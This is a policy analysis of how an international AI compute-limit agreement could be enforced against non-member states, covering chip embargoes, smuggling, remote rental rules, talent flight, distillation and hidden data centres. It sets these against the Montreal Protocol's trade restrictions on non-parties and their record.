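An embargo cuts off new chips but does not affect the existing stock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

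MIRI expects the stock of chips outside a coalition to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but gives no rate. Better algorithms make the rate less important because they let the surviving chips do more. Suppose a non-party starts with 10,000 chips and loses a tenth of them each year, leaving 7,290 after three years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, each remaining chip can then do the work of 27 at the start. Together, the remaining chips can do what would originally have taken about 197,000.

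If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a country outside the agreement would have to lose two thirds of its chips annually to stop its capability from growing. No plausible failure rate is that high. Chip ageing would help more if the coalition also slowed the spread of new algorithms. If the yearly efficiency gain fell to 10 per cent, losing a tenth of the chips each year would almost exactly offset it.

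Obsolescence depends on what chips other countries have. A non-party with old chips falls behind countries that keep buying new ones, but their purchases don't reduce its ability to reach a fixed limit on training. If an agreement also froze chip production, the non-party's rivals would be using old chips too.

### What controls on China have achieved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. By selling exceptions, the government is using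 controls partly as a bargaining tool, much as nuclear suppliers did when they exempted India from their rules.

The newest controls, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. This US Commerce Department rule restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers chips more likely to be diverted than in most countries. Companies with American parents are exempt if exporters report the sales. The United States may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in its export system.

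Chip smuggling is hard to measure. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Investigations can also be slow and contested. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have requested records on whether officials mishandled an inquiry into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore.

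China also makes its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if output has not grown since, 200,000 chips a year would fill twenty data centres of 10,000 chips each.

These controls seem to have left China with far fewer chips but not far behind in AI. Epoch AI attributes about 5.5 per cent of the world's stock of chips to China. Yet Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models still trail by only some months. The gap is not proportional to the chip shortage because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, learn from published research and use their own chips efficiently.

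This evidence suggests that an embargo alone would not keep a determined great power years behind the frontier. It does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close China would be without them. With unlimited chips, China might have caught up already.

### How a coalition with China would differ

The evidence from China is an imperfect guide to what a coalition that included China could do, because today's controls target the country with the most money, engineers and industrial capacity to resist them. China is now the main destination for smuggled chips. If it joined, it would help enforce the controls, and a smaller holdout would lose its most obvious alternative supplier. Chinese customs officers and intelligence services could also monitor trade routes that American investigators struggle to see.

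A coalition would have a harder goal than the United States has now. American controls succeed if they keep China behind, so they can tolerate some leakage, but an agreement based on the MIRI draft would fail if one outsider secretly trained a dangerous model. The median smuggling estimate of 140,000 chips is a modest fraction of the world's stock, but 1,000 chips could reach the draft's training ceiling within a month.

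The commitment of the founders, China and the United States, would also matter. Either might protect a useful partner, as China did with Pakistan and the United States did with India in nuclear trade. A coalition would work better than current controls only if both governments feared an outsider's AI more than they valued what the outsider could offer.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the existing US-led supply-chain coalition, does not include China. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington. On 15 November 2026 ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Japan, South Korea,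 India, Singapore, Australia, Britain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The declaration covers sensitive technologies, including components, software, know-how and manufacturing capacity, as well as the ports, power networks and communications systems that AI supply chains depend on. It calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective policies. The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", according to the text quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

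The pact does not require its signatories to refuse any sale. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation, without automatic trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Taiwan, which has the main chip factory, and the Netherlands, which has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, did not sign. Singapore signed on 15 November, and four days later the United States began requiring licences for chips sent there because of the risk of diversion.

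Some of the initiative's practical work could still help track chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed system that would start in Panama, verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to choose which cargo to inspect. The State Department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the outlet had found no public record of an award by mid-November.

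The declaration does not name China, though it refers to economic coercion and "non-market" practices. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of forming an exclusive circle to blockade the AI supply chain. China's official reaction would make it difficult to base a joint AI agreement on this group. China would probably insist on a new body whose rules it helped to write.

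### Renting chips remotely

A developer that cannot buy chips can rent them over the internet. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new American rule requires exporters to have a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

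The figure is easier to judge in H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts 16 H100s at 253,440 of the same units, or 15,840 each. The American threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s.

That many chips, running at 40 per cent of top speed, would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days. The threshold is 47 times the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. The threshold may suit the American aim of preventing Chinese companies from training the largest models, but it would be much too loose for the MIRI draft.

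The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that work as one system, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a job between two connected sites, but might be able to by renting several unconnected sites for separate experiments. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so someone has to check that a customer who claims to run one is not training something else. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so it is too early to know how well the rule works.

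An AI agreement could go further by keeping all large clusters in monitored facilities, as the MIRI draft does, and inspecting jobs from non-party customers. Cloud companies would have to identify those customers and trace who owns them. These checks would lose the companies business and expose commercial secrets. They would also burden hospitals and universities in countries that had stayed out for reasons unrelated to AI, unless inspectors could approve harmless work quickly.

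### Moving a company or its researchers

An AI company could move to a non-party, or its researchers could go there and start again. MIRI worries about talent flight because few people know how to advance frontier AI, so even a small group could make a large difference to a country that had no such experts. A party might also send its own researchers abroad to continue forbidden work in secret.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would forbid parties, and people and companies under their authority, from helping prohibited research anywhere. The ban would cover funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and supplying equipment. A bank or professor in a member country could therefore break the law by helping a laboratory in a country that never joined. MIRI also wants researchers who cross the coalition's red lines to risk arrest even after they move to a non-member country.

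International law generally lets a state apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad, but the state cannot arrest them there without the host country's consent. The threat of prosecution would work best on people who wanted to travel, keep property at home or visit their families. It would be much less effective against someone who intended to stay abroad, particularly if the host country offered citizenship.

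Withholding expertise would greatly restrict people's freedom. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's right to leave any country, with exceptions for national security and public order. The United States is a party to the covenant, but China has signed it without ratifying it. A government could probably justify stopping a few people with dangerous knowledge more easily than restricting travel for a whole profession. A ban on publishing or teaching would also meet strong objections in American courts, and cautious universities might avoid lawful research that came close to the prohibited kind.

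Alongside these restrictions, MIRI would have parties pay former AI developers to do safer research and offer asylum to people who exposed violations. If all of the roughly 5,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues count at the top companies accepted jobs costing $1 million a year each, the total would be $5 billion a year. That is a lot for a research programme but little compared with what AI companies spend on data centres. Paying researchers seems a better first measure than arrest, because it gives them a reason to stay without restricting everyone's movement. It would not persuade a founder who hoped to make billions or who believed the ban was wrong.

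### Copying and downloading models

A developer with few chips can also build on someone else's work through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

Distillation needs little computing power. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one). Adjusting a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of copied answers would take

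6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This is less than a fifth of the amount that the MIRI draft leaves unrestricted, and 16 H100s could do it in just over three days. A cap on training compute would therefore barely restrict the practice. Companies could verify identities, limit how much each account can ask, and look for customers who collect answers on a large scale. But a customer can spread questions among many accounts, and stricter checks would also affect ordinary users who want privacy.

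Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up. A student model can gain some of the teacher's ability with little compute, but surpassing it by much takes further research or training. If the coalition stopped building stronger models, outsiders would have nothing better to copy from it.

Open-weight models present a more lasting problem because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models that exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling. A non-party therefore already has models that no party could lawfully train again, and it can improve them without repeating the original training.

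Parties could stop publishing stronger models, and the MIRI draft's ban on assistance would cover publication that helps prohibited research. Withholding them would hurt smaller companies, academics who study how models work, and users who want to run a model without sending data to a large company. American policy is moving in the opposite direction, as the November 2026 rule formally removed an export control on model weights that had been part of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

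### How small a hidden data centre can be

An embargo also depends on finding chips that evaded it or were already abroad when it began. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for AI agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They concluded that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impractical.

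Their estimates depend on what a data centre looks like from outside. The last column below adds the time each would need for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling, assuming its chips run at 40 per cent of top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of its size | 29 days |
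| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none, as it fits in a shipping container | 8 years |

Governments could find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, if nobody tried to hide them. Detection is much less reliable below that size. In one test, software for recognising data centres found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal.

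Outside detection is more useful for enforcing high training limits than low ones. A site of 1,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in 29 days, so outside detection alone cannot enforce that limit. Two other proposals in the study would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take a site of 10,000 chips almost eight years and a site of 100,000 about nine and a half months. Detection could support such a limit for now, but algorithmic progress might soon make much smaller runs just as dangerous.

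The estimates are also optimistic about finding sites in non-parties. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace and checking electricity records requires help from its power companies, and a non-party would refuse both. But the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

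A developer could avoid large sites by spreading a training run over many small ones connected by the internet. MIRI built a simulator of this and found that it was feasible under the original draft, because someone caught with a site too small to register could deny that it belonged to a larger network. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI says the change nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many sites.

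The network would then need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it, so it would be unlikely to stay secret inside the coalition. This offers less protection against a non-party government, which could run such a network openly and would not accept the memory limit.

### A small host and a great power compared

Suppose a small country with 2,000 H100s and no chip factories takes in 100 researchers from a large AI company, and the coalition stops all sales, rentals and technical help on the day they arrive. The country's chips could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁵ in five months, but 10²⁷ would take 40 years. The embargo would be nearly useless if AI became dangerous at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but extremely effective if it became dangerous only at 10²⁷.

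That second result would weaken over time. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after five years the 2,000 chips could match today's run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. The coalition would have to use the delay to persuade the country to join, buy its chips or get the researchers to return. It would have considerable leverage, because a small country depends on trade and has few chips to give up. A Gulf state with large data centres would be harder to persuade, which is why MIRI considers it vital to bring in every country that has many chips.

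A great power outside the agreement would be harder to restrain. If the 1.12 million chips attributed to China were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days. The chips vary in speed and have many owners, but the government could requisition enough of them to run a very large project. The United States would be even harder to restrain because its companies own most of the world's AI chips and design nearly all the best ones.

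| Measure | Small host | China outside | United States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips | Strong | Partial, since China makes its own | Very weak |
| Refusing chip-making machines and memory | Adds little, since it has no chip factories | Strong for some years | Weak |
| Cutting off rented chips | Strong | Partial | Very weak |
| Banning help from party citizens | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak |
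| Satellite monitoring | Finds large sites | Finds large sites | Finds large sites |

If China stayed outside an agreement, denying it lithography machines and memory chips would be the most durable measure, because those take longest to replace. Limiting its access to rented chips and American models would also slow it somewhat. But the United States already uses most of these measures, and Chinese developers remain no more than some months behind. The measures could slow the growth of China's computing power, but they could not make China respect a training limit.

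Even those measures would mostly be unavailable if the United States stayed outside. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, so all three would be unlikely to join an embargo led by China. China could restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets, as it did in 2025. This could raise costs and delay new equipment, but American companies would keep the chips they already had. The other parties could also offer jobs to American researchers, but the United States could still offer them work at the strongest AI companies, with the largest data centres.

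## Banning trade with non-parties: the Montreal Protocol

A non-party trade restriction obliges a treaty's parties to limit trade in specified goods with non-parties. Supply denial stops outsiders from buying what they need, and this kind of restriction can also stop them from selling to parties. The best-known example is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, under which states that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, but how much the threat of trade restrictions contributed is disputed, because the parties also paid developing countries to comply and substitutes for the restricted chemicals soon became cheap.

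### What Article 4 restricts

The protocol first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Later amendments added other chemicals. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out the rules below. The dates are for the original chemicals.

| Trade with a non-party | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
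| Importing the chemicals | Ban from 1 January 1990 | Adopted |
| Exporting the chemicals | Ban from 1 January 1993 | Adopted |
| Importing products that contain them | Parties must agree a list, then ban the listed products within a year | List took effect in May 1992 |
| Importing products made with them but not containing them | Parties must decide by 1994 whether a ban is feasible | Rejected in 1993 |
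| Exporting technology for making or using them | Parties must discourage it and offer no new subsidies for such exports | Adopted, with an exception for recycling and substitutes |

The product list covered refrigerators, air conditioners, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and a type of raw material for plastics. A party could exempt itself from the product ban by formally objecting to the list.

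The unused option, a ban on everything made with CFCs, would have reached much further. It could have covered a large part of world trade, because manufacturers in the late 1980s used CFCs to clean circuit boards and flash-freeze food. But customs officers could not have enforced it. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), an expert panel found that some of these products contained only faint traces of the chemicals and others, including electronics, had no detectable amount. The parties dropped the idea at their 1993 meeting.

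Under Article 4, paragraph 8, a non-party is exempt from the trade ban if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and has submitted data to prove it. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how a committee of ten parties evaluated such data.

Conversely, under paragraph 9, a state that has joined the protocol but not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added. This affected many parties in 1997, when 116 of the 163 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 and only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992.

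### Starting and leaving the treaty

Under Article 16, the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states had ratified it and together they accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. That year the United States consumed 364,000 tonnes and the European Community 343,000, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. China consumed 46,600 tonnes and India 2,390. If either the United States or the Community had refused to join, nearly every other large consumer would have had to ratify for the protocol to enter into force.

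Article 19 lets a party withdraw with one year's notice, starting four years after it takes on the first limits on CFCs. Unlike a state leaving the NPT, it does not have to give reasons. But a state that left the Montreal Protocol would become a non-party, and Article 4 would bar parties from trading the chemicals with it unless it still kept to the limits. The drafters could make withdrawal easy because the trade ban gave parties an economic reason to stay.

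### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

A government that stays out of an ozone treaty can free-ride, benefiting from a healthier ozone layer while avoiding the cost of replacing CFCs. Without a trade ban, staying out therefore looks better no matter how many others join. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that the trade ban turned this free-riding problem into a coordination problem, in which each government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

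Suppose that joining costs a state 6 units, and that each member reduces an outsider's gains from trade by 0.2. With n members, an outsider loses 0.2n. Joining pays when

0.2n > 6, or n > 30.

| Members | Loss from staying out | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 | Stay out |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | Stay out |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 40 | 8 | 6 | Join |
| 100 | 20 | 6 | Join |

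The same treaty with the same penalties can end up with no members or with every country as a member, depending on how many members governments expect it to have. If they expect only 20, nobody wants to join and existing members want to leave. If they expect 40, outsiders join, which makes staying out worse for the rest, until every country has joined.

A threshold for entry into force helps governments reach the better outcome. If the treaty takes effect only after more than 30 states have ratified, a government can ratify early without the risk of paying 6 units in a treaty that fails. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret Montreal's threshold this way. Montreal's minimum of eleven states would be far too few in the example, which treats all states as equal. But Montreal also required the ratifying states to account for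 two thirds of world consumption. This ensured that the founders controlled most of the market, which matters more to an exporter than their number.

### Why the threat was believable

The example so far leaves out the harm a trade ban does to members. Suppose there are 100 states and each member loses 0.05 for every state still outside. With n other members, a state that joins loses 6 + 0.05 × (99 − n), so it is better off joining only once 44 others have joined. If members lose 0.2 for every state outside, as much as outsiders lose for every member, the threshold rises to 65. Governments might also doubt that members would carry out a ban that hurt them so much.

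*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) treats credibility as the central condition for enforcement and observes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Montreal's ban was credible because members benefited from imposing it. It prevented leakage, in which factories could have moved to non-parties as members cut their own CFC production, then sold the chemicals back to members. The ban was also narrow. A member that applied it gave up some trade in chemicals and refrigerators, but could still buy a non-party's oil or wheat.

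Barrett adds that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. He compares this with the dispute over the tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the tariffs, and the European Union prepared to retaliate with its own on goods such as Florida citrus. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

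Barrett and Dannenberg are more doubtful about broader penalties. They model a group of states that puts tariffs on countries that refuse to contribute to a shared goal, such as a stable climate. If those countries can retaliate, either free-riding remains each country's best choice, or the result is a coordination problem like the one above, in which full membership is best for everyone but staying out is safer for each government acting alone.

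They also tested this in a laboratory game in which players could link trade to contributions to a common good. In one version, a single player could force the link on everyone. In the other, it took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point. Groups tried the link more often in the first version, but they made it work more often in the second and earned more overall. The game leaves out almost everything that makes diplomacy hard, but the result supports a high threshold for entry into force over a ban that a few states start by themselves.

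### Did the ban bring states in?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments agree on the protocol |
| January 1989 | It enters into force |
| January 1990 | The import ban begins |
| June 1990 | The London meeting creates a fund for developing countries |
| 1991 | China joins |
| 1992 | South Korea and India join |
| January 1993 | The export ban begins |
| September 1997 | The treaty has 163 parties, and 24 states remain outside |

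Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting, according to the OECD. By then the import ban had been in force for months, and governments had known about it for almost three years. China and India said openly that they would join only if they received enough money. The timing suggests that the fund mattered more than the ban for these two countries, the largest holdouts. The OECD concludes that the fund brought in China and India, and that the ban then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else.

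South Korea is the strongest example in favour of the ban. Its factories supplied 36 per cent of the country's consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient, so losing foreign supplies would not have hurt it for long. It also expected the cost of adapting to be much higher than any help from the fund. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and a possible ban on products made with CFCs threatened its access to American and European customers. South Korea seems to have joined in 1992 largely because of this threat, although the parties decided in 1993 that such a ban was unworkable and never adopted it.

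Brack (1996), a book-length study of the trade provisions, also concludes that they helped significantly to attract members. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, described them as in effect the only way to enforce the protocol. He helped write the treaty, so his view is well informed but not impartial.

Statistical studies disagree. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate*, tested whether governments' decisions to ratify depended on one another. They rejected free-riding as a motive for staying out and found little evidence that states followed their largest trading partners. They concluded that most states acted without regard to what others did. These results fit poorly with Barrett's theory, because a trade ban should hurt a state most when its main trading partners have joined the treaty.

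Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled when states ratified, with every government reconsidering membership in each period. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's finding that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused other states to ratify, because of the trade restriction. Since almost every state eventually joined, the timing of ratification is probably more informative than a record of who had ratified by a certain date. But many governments were also reacting to the same news about the ozone hole and the same fall in the price of substitutes, and it is hard for any model to separate these shared causes from governments' influence on one another.

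The ban worked less well for the protocol's amendments. From August 1993, parties to the London Amendment could not trade the chemicals it covered with states that had not ratified it. Four years later, 47 parties to the protocol still had not ratified it, even though most of the market was in states that had. Many of the 47 probably used so little of these chemicals that the ban barely affected them.

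Wider trade agreements seem to have led some governments to ratify the protocol's amendments sooner. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, identified 44 regional trade agreements with clauses on ozone-destroying chemicals or the protocol itself. Countries in these agreements ratified the amendments faster, as did countries in trade agreements without such clauses, though to a lesser extent. Governments apparently worried about losing trade, but these agreements put far more trade at stake than Article 4 does.

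### Cheap substitutes, money and self-interest

In the example, anything that lowers the cost of joining also lowers the tipping point. If good substitutes reduce the cost from 6 to 3, joining is worthwhile with 16 members instead of 31. If a fund then covers the remaining 3, joining costs nothing and the treaty hardly needs a ban.

Substitutes did become cheap, but few people expected it. American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, and $128 billion of equipment relied on them. Industry insisted that no affordable alternative existed. DeSombre (2000) agrees in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that no substitute was readily apparent when negotiations began. Costs then fell quickly. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year.

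The treaty caused part of this progress. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* presents evidence that the limits on CFCs triggered a substantial increase in research on alternatives. Cheap substitutes therefore cannot explain why the first states signed in 1987, but they probably made joining much easier for the states that did so in the 1990s.

The Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed on in London, pays the extra costs that developing countries face in complying. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India. Rich countries finance the fund and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing and developed countries each hold seven seats on its executive committee, so recipients have an equal say in how to spend the money. The fund also gives the parties some leverage over members. Victor recounts that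 when Mauritania failed to report its data, a threat to cut off its funding produced almost immediate results.

Research on other treaties also suggests that such payments matter. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveyed statistical studies of environmental agreements and reports that states are more likely to ratify treaties that offer financial help. Stricter obligations make states less likely to ratify, but stricter monitoring and enforcement do not seem to deter them.

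Self-interest explains much of what the founders did. Dutch and American researchers cited by the OECD estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without controls. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein notes that the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously but voted 95–0 against the approach taken in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* summarizes Sunstein's explanation, which is that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer exceeded the costs for most countries and would have justified acting alone for some influential states.

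Early emissions data fit this account. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with each government doing what was already in its own interest. National income and two measures of public preferences explained most of the variation in these cuts.

Producers also had something to gain. DeSombre writes that American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. DuPont, the largest American producer, had said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in large quantities within about five years, given the right incentives. A worldwide phase-out would create customers for those alternatives.

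On balance, the United States and other rich founders would probably have cut CFCs without a trade ban, and China and India joined mainly for the funding. The ban was most important in persuading export-dependent countries such as South Korea to join. It also discouraged companies from moving production abroad, though the evidence for this is indirect. The OECD found very few documented cases of relocation, but this may be because companies had almost nowhere to move once nearly every country had joined.

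### Cheating by members

Article 4 applies only to trade with non-parties, so it does not protect parties from each other. In the 1990s smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals a year, mostly to supply owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries. Developing countries could still produce CFCs legally, and the limits did not cover recycled chemicals, so smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones. In 1997 the parties agreed to license all imports and exports, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with parties that failed to set up a licensing system.

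A more serious case emerged in 2018, when scientists noticed that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. Manufacturers had used this gas to make insulating foam, and all production should have ended by 2010. The following year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large share of the new emissions to eastern China, where they had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. Lundberg and colleagues cite this as evidence that China increased production and use in violation of the protocol. By 2019, after Chinese authorities had tightened enforcement, emissions from the region had fallen back.

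China was a party, so the trade ban did not apply to it. The parties can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, but they reserve this for extreme cases and normally offer help. When Russia missed its phase-out deadline in 1996, for instance, they recommended that it receive international funding. Victor notes that some governments had been reluctant to adopt a tougher procedure because they were unsure whether they could meet their own targets.

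Barrett warns that if a treaty's trade ban applies only to states that refuse to join, a government can avoid the ban by joining and then ignoring its obligations. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem because most members wanted to comply and were able to with the fund's help. A treaty whose members had stronger reasons to cheat would need penalties for members that violate it as well as for non-parties.

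### The delayed ban in the Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced earlier refrigerants and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in 2019, but its ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033, and only if at least 70 parties have ratified by then. One reason for the delay may be that the last group of developing countries does not have to freeze its use of HFCs until 2028.

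About 160 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by late 2024, more than eight years before the trade ban could start. Many states will evidently accept new limits without an immediate trade penalty. However, they were joining an established treaty with a working fund, and companies planning factories that will run for decades already have to allow for the ban in 2033. Kigali therefore weakens the case that a ban must be in force to attract members, but it doesn't show how many would have joined if the amendment had contained no ban.

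### Is the ban compatible with world trade law?

Under Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, a WTO member that gives an advantage to one country's products must give it to the same products from every other member. Article XI generally prohibits import and export bans. A party to the Montreal Protocol that allows halon imports from one WTO member but bans them from another appears to break both rules.

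Article XX of the GATT allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and for measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources. A government that relies on these exceptions must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use the environment as a pretext for protecting its own industry.

Defenders of the ban can point out that paragraph 8 of the protocol's Article 4 exempts a non-party that complies, so the ban depends on how a country treats the ozone layer rather than on whether it has signed. The protocol also limits members' own production, which makes it hard to call the ban protectionist. A non-party could answer that it never agreed to the limits and has to seek its exemption from a meeting in which it has no vote. It could also argue that the ban was not "necessary", since the parties might have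 achieved as much with money. The defenders seem to have the better case, since few developing countries joined before the harsher trade measures and the fund were both in prospect.

The option to ban products made with CFCs would have been harder to defend, because it treated identical goods differently depending on how they were made. The parties dropped it for practical reasons before anyone could challenge it. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted that an American import ban based on how shrimp were caught could qualify for the conservation exception, though it faulted the United States for applying the ban unfairly. Barrett and Dannenberg call the WTO's position on such measures ambiguous, but they read its rulings as more favourable to joint action than to action by a single country.

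No WTO member had challenged the protocol's trade rules by the time the OECD reviewed them in 1997. The 24 remaining non-parties then had a combined population of about 120 million and no significant chemical industry, so hardly any country had a reason to bring a case. Near-universal membership has since made a challenge even less likely, so it remains unsettled whether WTO rules would allow similar restrictions under a treaty with powerful non-parties. The GATT's exceptions also apply only to goods, while selling access to an AI model over the internet is a service and comes under a separate agreement.

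## Closing AI markets to non-parties and rewarding members

Market restrictions limit what non-parties may sell to members, whereas denying them chips limits what they may buy. Because market restrictions reduce a country's income, they can influence only governments that want foreign customers. No government has yet closed its market to AI because the seller's country rejected an agreement, so the evidence comes from proposals and narrower national rules.

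### Certifying countries or banning services

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 chips. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

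The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines. National regulators impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of the standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

Judging the country instead of the product would be especially useful for AI, because tests at the border could not show that a model was safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute as saying evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

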